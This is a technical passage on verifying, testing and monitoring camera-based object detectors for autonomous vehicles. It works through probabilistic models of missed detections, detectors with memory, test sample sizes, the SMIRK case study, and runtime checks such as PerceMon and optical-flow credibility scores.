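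Using the same miss probability, 0.1, in all three states assumes that misses are independent. In the earlier model of clustered misses, the probability of a miss after a miss is 0.8, so the probability of a miss after a hit must be 0.022 to keep the long-run miss rate at 10 per cent. With these values, the chance of three misses in a row during the encounter rises to 53 per cent.

The TaxiNet model makes the same assumption, because it draws each estimate from the confusion-matrix row for the aircraft's current position, regardless of previous estimates. A model checker does not require this assumption. An engineer can add the last few outputs to the state and give each combination its own probability, as in the clustered calculation. The engineer has to measure these probabilities on sequences, because an ordinary confusion matrix does not contain them.

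#### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses two other errors in such models. A miss rate estimated from a limited number of images is only approximate, and a single rate for a range of distances can differ from the true rate at a particular distance. If a detector misses 2 per cent of cars at 20 metres and 14 per cent at 30 metres, an average of 8 per cent understates the miss rate at 30 metres.

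Cleaveland and colleagues give each probability a lower and an upper limit. Confidence intervals account for the limited data, and logistic regression, which fits a curve to the hits and misses, estimates how the rate changes within a range. The model checker then calculates the lowest probability of safety for any values within these limits. They prove that, with high probability, this result does not overstate the system's safety.

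The experiments tested the method on an automatic emergency brake with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. The model's estimates were conservative in them, but those of simpler models were not. The detector outputs only whether it has detected an obstacle, and the controller has no memory, so the system does not include a tracker.

The ranges can account for some dependence between frames, but only if the chance of another miss stays within the range whatever happened in earlier frames. Suppose the range for the miss rate is 6 to 14 per cent. The model then allows a probability of at most 0.14³, or 0.27 per cent, that the detector misses three given consecutive frames. If the detector had a 10 per cent chance of missing the first frame and an 80 per cent chance of missing each frame after a miss, the probability would be 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4 per cent.

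### Networks that process several frames

The methods above treat the detector as a network without memory. A network can also do some of the tracking, by taking several frames as one input or by carrying information from each frame to the next.

In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) studied networks that classify whole videos. A convolutional part extracts features from each frame, and a recurrent part tracks how those features change over time. For videos from the UCF101 dataset, Wu and Kwiatkowska calculated lower and upper bounds on the maximum safe radius, the size up to which no disturbance can change the network's classification. If the lower bound were 0.02 and the upper bound 0.05, every disturbance up to 0.02 would be harmless, and the radius could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

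In later work in this direction, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) worked on proofs of robustness for video classifiers, and Pal and colleagues on networks that process measurements over varying lengths of time. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a verification tool extended to new kinds of network, cites both.

The requirement that a clip keeps its class is a single-input property, with a whole clip as the input instead of one frame. It can still be useful for a sequence if the network's task is to report an object that is visible throughout the clip. A proof for a clip of K frames then shows that the network meets a deadline by reporting the object by the end of those K frames. To show that the network does not lose the object later, the engineer needs another proof for each following clip.

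#### A detector with memory

A recurrent network raises the additional question of what its memory contains when the encounter begins. In a simplified example, the network reduces each frame to a number x between 0 and 1, which measures how clearly the frame shows the object. Its memory s changes according to:

sₜ = 0.6sₜ₋₁ + 0.4xₜ

The network reports the object if s is at least 0.5. Suppose x is at least 0.9 in a normal frame and 0 in a blank one, in which glare hides the object. If s is at least 0.9 before a normal frame, it is at least 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.9 afterwards. The range s ≥ 0.9 is an invariant, which means the memory s cannot leave it while the frames stay normal. The proof covers any number of normal frames without examining each one.

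A blank frame lowers the memory from 0.9 to 0.54, which is still a hit. A second blank frame directly afterwards would lower it to 0.32, which is a miss. The memory also needs time to recover before the network can tolerate another blank frame:

| Normal frames between two blank ones | Lowest memory before the second blank frame | Memory after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.32 | miss |
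| 1 | 0.68 | 0.41 | miss |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.46 | miss |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.49 | miss |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.51 | hit |

If blank frames keep arriving with four normal ones between them, the memory before each blank frame never falls below 0.849, so every frame remains a hit. This proves that the detector finds the object in every frame as long as at most one of any five consecutive frames is blank.

Real recurrent networks have many memory values and nonlinear calculations, so a verifier can usually find only approximate ranges for those values. If the verifier processes the frames one at a time, it computes each range from the previous one, and the error can grow. If every frame widened the range by 10 per cent, the range would be about 190 times as wide after 55 frames. An invariant avoids this growth, but it must cover every memory value that earlier driving could have produced.

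### What each method has proved

| Method | What it proves | Main assumption | Largest case shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several copies of the network | No single shared disturbance causes more than a certain number of misses | The images are known, and the disturbance has a simple form | 50 handwritten digits in under 16 seconds (Banerjee and Singh) |
| Camera model and unrolling | The vehicle avoids the unsafe states | The generated images include those of the real camera | Three steps with 32 by 32 colour images in 3,609 hours (Cai and colleagues) |
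| Perception contract | The vehicle is safe if every output is permitted for its state | The network keeps to the contract, which engineers check only on data | A flight system with 12 dimensions (*Refining Perception Contracts*) |
| Automaton over the outputs | The vehicle is safe if the sequence of outputs satisfies the rule | The network satisfies the rule, and the model of the vehicle is correct | 303 possible outputs and a rule with 301 states (Păsăreanu and colleagues) |
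| Probabilistic model | A lower limit on the probability that the system is safe | The chance of a miss depends only on the state in the model | YOLO11 in a simulated emergency brake (Cleaveland and colleagues) |
| Network with several frames or memory | The output stays correct for every permitted change to the frames | The changes cover what happens in operation | Video classifiers on UCF101, with bounds on the safe change (Wu and Kwiatkowska) |

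## Testing on recorded drives and monitoring in operation

Because no proof yet covers a full-size detector in real traffic, engineers test the detector on recorded drives before release and monitor its outputs while the vehicle is driving. People can label every object in a recorded drive, so a test can count the detector's misses directly. These labels aren't available during live driving, so a monitoring program has to infer misses from other evidence.

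### Scoring a recorded drive

A test of a sequence requirement takes five steps:

1. Label every relevant object in every frame and give it one identity for the whole recording, including frames in which another object hides it.
2. Use the vehicle's motion to mark when the system must see each object. For the stopped car at 40 km/h, the encounter begins at 34.7 metres, whether or not the detector has found the car by then.
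3. Run the detector on the frames in order, at the frame rate of the vehicle's own computer. Record a hit or a miss for each frame, and count dropped frames as misses.
4. Check the deadline for the first detection, then slide the window along the rest of the strip one frame at a time. If any check fails, count the encounter as one failure.
5. Report the share of failed encounters, the delay to the first detection and the longest later gap beside the miss rate.

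The table applies this to four invented approaches to the stopped car, each 55 frames long and without a tracker. The detector must first detect the car by the eleventh frame, and after that it may miss the car in at most four frames in a row.

| Encounter | Missed frames | Miss rate | First hit | Longest later gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | every fifth frame from 5 to 50 | 18% | frame 1 | 1 frame | pass |
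| B | 1 to 8 | 15% | frame 9 | none | pass |
| C | 30 to 34 | 9% | frame 1 | 5 frames | fail |
| D | none | 0% | frame 1 | none | pass |

Encounter C fails although the detector missed fewer frames there than in A or B. The overall miss rate of 10.5 per cent does not reveal this failure. Step 4 counts encounters rather than windows because, under a rule of at most four misses in any 17 frames, the single gap in C would make 13 overlapping windows fail.

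The images in a recorded drive stay the same whatever the tested detector outputs. If the recorded vehicle kept braking during a gap in detection, the later images show the stopped car at distances that resulted from that braking. With the tested detector in control, the vehicle might have accelerated, and its camera would have captured different images. Replaying a drive can therefore show that a gap was too long, but engineers need a simulator or a test track to see what the vehicle would have done next.

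### The delay to the first detection

Average precision, the usual score for object detectors, does not measure how late a detector first finds an object in a video (Mao and others, 2019). It combines precision, the share of reported objects that are real, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports, over a range of confidence thresholds, and it stays the same if the images are reordered.

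Suppose two detectors each miss the stopped car in ten of its 55 frames and are otherwise identical. The first detector's misses are scattered, while the second's all come at the start. Both have the same average precision, but with the second detector, the vehicle travels 11 metres and uses 1.0 of its 1.18 seconds before it first detects the stopped car.

An average delay can hide the worst cases too. If a detector finds each of 99 cars after 0.2 seconds and never finds the hundredth, the average is still 0.2 seconds, because the missed car has no delay to include. The report should therefore give the share of encounters in which the detector missed the deadline, including those in which it never found the object. Engineers should also compare delays at the same rate of false detections, because a lower confidence threshold usually gives earlier detections but more false ones.

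### Keeping encounters together

Engineers usually train a detector on one part of their data and test it on another. If they randomly assign 80 per cent of the frames to training and the rest to testing, a test frame from the middle of a recording has a 96 per cent chance that at least one of its two neighbours is in the training data. The neighbour shows the same car from almost the same position. The test then measures how well the detector recognises near-copies of its training images, and does not reveal the misses that an unfamiliar car would cause.

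All frames of an encounter must therefore go into the same part of the data split. Borg and colleagues kept the frames of each video together when they divided SMIRK's development data into training and validation images. They also used different simulated people at each stage, with three for development, two for internal tests and three for the final verification. On real roads, the same parked car can appear in several drives, so it is safer to split the data by place and date as well.

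### How many encounters a test needs

The taxiing aircraft's target allows the system to miss a sign in 2 out of 10,000 encounters. If the true failure rate were exactly that high, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent encounters would be (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ. To support the target at 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9998 = 14,978

The test therefore needs about 15,000 encounters without a failure, or about 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. If failures occur, the test needs more encounters.

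| Failures in the test | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 38,800 |

A plan that allows no failures will often reject a good system. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, half of what the target permits, the system would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a failure. Engineers should choose the number of permitted failures before the test, because extending a test until the result looks good makes the actual confidence lower than the claimed one. If they retrain the detector on the failures they found, those encounters become training data, and the next test needs new ones.

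Pai calculates a different number, 26,393 independent samples, for the miss rate on single images. He wants the rate measured in a test to lie within 0.012 of the true rate, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. The tolerance of 0.012 is half the difference between his limit of 0.1 on test images and his limit of 0.124 on the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its true value, then gives:

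n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393

The inequality makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, so the number is pessimistic. Pai notes that a normal approximation would need fewer samples. With a miss rate of 0.1, it would need about 6,800.

Neither number counts consecutive frames, because a second image of the same sign adds little information if the detector's outputs for the two images nearly always agree. A common approximation for the number of independent samples that n frames are worth is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the outputs within one encounter. With 12 frames per encounter, 26,393 frames would be worth:

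- 26,393 samples if the outputs were independent (ρ = 0)
- about 4,100 samples if the correlation were 0.5
- about 2,200 samples, one per encounter, if all 12 outputs always agreed (ρ = 1)

An engineer could avoid the problem by taking one image from each approach to a different sign. But this would require 26,393 approaches, more than the 15,000 needed to test the safety target itself, and would still not show how the misses are grouped.

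Encounters can also depend on each other. Suppose a team records 15,000 approaches to only 150 signs, and one sign in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises. There is an 86 per cent chance that none of the 150 signs is of this kind, so the test would probably show no failures, although the true failure rate is at least five times the target. The team needs many different signs, airports and lighting conditions as well as many approaches.

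### How SMIRK's developers tested it

Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK's five-frame requirement by counting failing windows rather than failing scenarios. The final verification ran 1,848 scenarios, 616 for each of three simulated people, and found 201 failing windows for the detector. Those windows could all come from one scenario or from 201 different ones, so the share of scenarios that broke the requirement could be anywhere from 0.05 to 11 per cent. Even if no scenario had contained a dangerous gap, the calculation used for the aircraft would support a claimed failure rate no lower than about 1 in 600.

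That calculation also assumes a random sample of the situations the system will meet, whereas Borg and colleagues chose the scenarios from a grid. Most are crossings at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. The grid covers the operating conditions evenly but does not reflect how often each combination occurs. In all these recordings SMIRK's own car stood still while the pedestrian moved, so the images do not show how quickly a pedestrian grows in the frame when the car is approaching fast.

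The tests of the complete system did include a moving car. Borg and colleagues selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of six factors, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. They measured the time from the radar's first warning to the start of braking, a direct measure of detection delay. The delay was zero in all 25 scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s. This left only about a second before the collision, too little time for immediate detection to prevent it.

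Testing whole encounters is especially important for SMIRK because once its second network rejects an object, the system keeps rejecting it whatever later images show. Borg and colleagues justify this design by the operating conditions, which allow only one object at a time. But if the network wrongly rejected a pedestrian once, the system would miss that pedestrian for the rest of the encounter, and a test that scored each image separately would record only one miss.

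The second network wrongly rejected the simulated construction worker most often, but he appears in only four of the 25 system scenarios. SMIRK braked at once in all four. If the system rejected him at the start of an encounter 9 per cent of the time, roughly the estimated miss rate for him at close range, there would still be a 69 per cent chance that all four tests succeed.

### Checking outputs without labels

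PerceMon, the monitoring program by Balakrishnan and colleagues, evaluates temporal formulas while the detector is running. They connected it to a driving simulator, the YOLO object detector and a tracker, and simulated two dangerous situations, one where a cyclist crosses a badly lit road after sunset and one where a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. PerceMon checked whether confident detections were also present in the previous frame, and whether each object's box overlapped its previous box.

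The checks were fast, but the time grew steeply with the number of objects.

| Average number of objects | Time per frame, previous detection | Time per frame, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

At ten frames per second, 0.63 milliseconds is less than 1 per cent of the time available for a frame. But doubling the number of objects from five to ten multiplied the time by about 27 for one formula and 39 for the other, so checking a crowded street could take much longer. Balakrishnan and colleagues report only computing times, not how many detector errors the formulas caught or how many false alarms they raised.

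A monitor also has to raise its alarm early enough. PerceMon can wait for a set number of later frames before it evaluates a formula. For the stopped car, the rule "detected again within five frames" becomes false only at the fifth consecutive miss, 0.4 seconds after the first. The next frame arrives 0.1 seconds later, after the 0.48 seconds have passed. An alarm after the second miss would leave time to respond, for example by holding the speed instead of accelerating.

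Kang and others (2020) used model assertions, which are checks developers write for a model's outputs, to look for flickering detections. A flickering object is detected, missed and soon detected again, as in the strip H H M M H. Such a check can find useful examples in unlabelled recordings, because the detections on both sides of the gap suggest the object was there throughout. In operation, however, the check can raise an alarm only after the gap ends, when the object is detected again. If the object is never detected again, there is no alarm.

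#### Using motion in the image

A check can raise an alarm during the gap if it has evidence that the object is still in view. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024), in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, take this evidence from optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between two images. Their score, c-flow, is meant to be close to 1 for a correct detection and close to 0 when the detector has probably missed a pedestrian. The calculation has four steps:

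1. Take the pedestrian's box in the current frame and the preceding ones. If the detector has just lost the pedestrian, estimate the current position from at least two detections in the last five frames.
2. Find the median horizontal motion of the pixels inside each box.
3. Fit a straight line to these values over time and add up the deviations from it to get ε. A large ε means that the motion has changed suddenly.
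4. Divide the change in the box's diagonal since the previous frame, Δd, by ε and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function.

The published formula is incomplete. The deviations from an ordinary least-squares line always add up to zero, so the calculation presumably uses their absolute values or squares. Lyssenko and colleagues also don't state how they normalise Δd and ε, which an engineer would need to know to reproduce the score.

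The c-flow score was tested on 142 pedestrian tracks from the Argoverse driving recordings. With a threshold of 0.1, it flagged 88 per cent of the misses that occurred less than two seconds before a possible collision, and at most 1 per cent of the correct detections. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged every miss in the last second and 94 per cent of those between one and two seconds, but also up to 2 per cent of the correct detections. If the check ran ten times a second on one nearby pedestrian, a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every five seconds.

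These results used labelled boxes wherever the detector had missed the pedestrian. With estimated boxes, the score identified about 97 per cent of the misses it had identified with labels. However, only 17 of the 142 tracks contained a critical detection error, and misses in the same track are not independent, so the percentages are based on few encounters.

The five-frame limit also restricts how long the check works during a run of misses. At the fourth miss in a row, the five frames before it still include two detections. At the fifth, they include only one, so the system can no longer estimate a box. The check could therefore warn during the four missed frames that the stopped-car case permits, but would stop working just as the gap became dangerous. Lyssenko and colleagues suggest that estimated boxes could replace missing detections, which would extend this period, although each estimate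 would then depend on earlier ones.

#### Learning which conditions cause misses

Salvi and colleagues built a monitor for the stopped-car case that checks the driving conditions instead of earlier detections. It learns rules from labels such as weather and time of day and from measurements such as brightness and contrast. The rules are fuzzy, meaning that a situation can belong to a category by degrees. They sort images into ten groups, and the monitor treats two of these as unreliable, including one that represents dark images of city streets on clear nights.

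The monitor learns from single images, so it cannot count consecutive misses. It could still be useful for sequences, because darkness often lasts for a whole encounter and may cause many misses in a row. The monitor also does not need an earlier detection of the object.

However, the monitor detected none of the hazardous misses in the published test. The table shows three of the monitors that Salvi and colleagues compared. Each figure is a share of the test images.

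| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |
| Random alarms | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |

Salvi and colleagues argue that the fuzzy monitor had little room for improvement because they had already excluded the two unreliable groups from the permitted driving conditions. Its main advantage is its low number of false alarms, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have caught just as many hazardous misses with no false alarms. The test set contained only about 2,300 images under the permitted conditions, so the 0.50 per cent is roughly 11 images. The first two columns do not add up to the same total for every monitor, although they should, because the detector was the same. The monitors may not have processed exactly the same images.

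#### Comparing several detectors

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between detectors as a sign of unreliable perception. The researchers, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran five detectors on images of a stop sign, mostly from a simulator. For each image, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five confidence values, counting any value below 0.20 as zero. If four detectors report the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and one misses it, the mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.36.

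The mean must reach a threshold while the sign is still farther away than the vehicle's stopping distance. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. If the mean is below the threshold at any point within that distance, Vassilev and colleagues classify the situation as unsafe. A single such drop in confidence counts as a failure even if the detectors recognised the sign in every earlier frame. This is stricter than the stopped-car requirement, which allows short gaps.

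Fog and a low sun reduced the detectors' performance most, and distance worsened the effect of every disturbance. Distance matters most on wet roads, where the detectors must recognise the sign from almost twice as far away. Vassilev and colleagues chose the threshold for this manoeuvre, so another vehicle or speed would need its own.

### Objects missed from the start

If the detector never finds a pedestrian, its output is the same as for an empty road, so a consistency check has nothing to compare. PerceMon's two formulas are then true, a flickering check finds no interrupted track, and c-flow has no box to examine.

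Several detectors running side by side can reveal such an object if at least one finds it. But all five in the stop-sign study were trained on the same collection of images, so they could all have difficulty detecting a type of object that is rare in it.

A second sensor can provide evidence independent of the camera. If a radar tracks an object in the vehicle's path and the camera's detector reports nothing there, a monitor can raise an alarm in the first frame. Engineers can also use radar tracks to search recorded drives for objects that the camera's detector never found. But radar often cannot identify an object. SMIRK's radar reports pedestrians and traffic cones in the same way, and SMIRK must brake only for pedestrians, so a disagreement between the radar and the camera is not necessarily an error. The same disagreement would be a much clearer warning in a car that must avoid any large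 obstacle.

The benefit also depends on how the system combines the two sensors. Suppose each sensor completely misses 1 object in 100, independently of the other. If the system responds when either sensor detects an object, it misses 1 object in 10,000. If it requires both to detect the object, as SMIRK does, it misses about 1 in 50. A system that responds to either sensor also responds to the false detections of both, and its advantage shrinks if the sensors share a weakness. For example, if a parked van hid 1 pedestrian in 1,000 from both the radar and the camera, that system would miss about 11 in 10,000.
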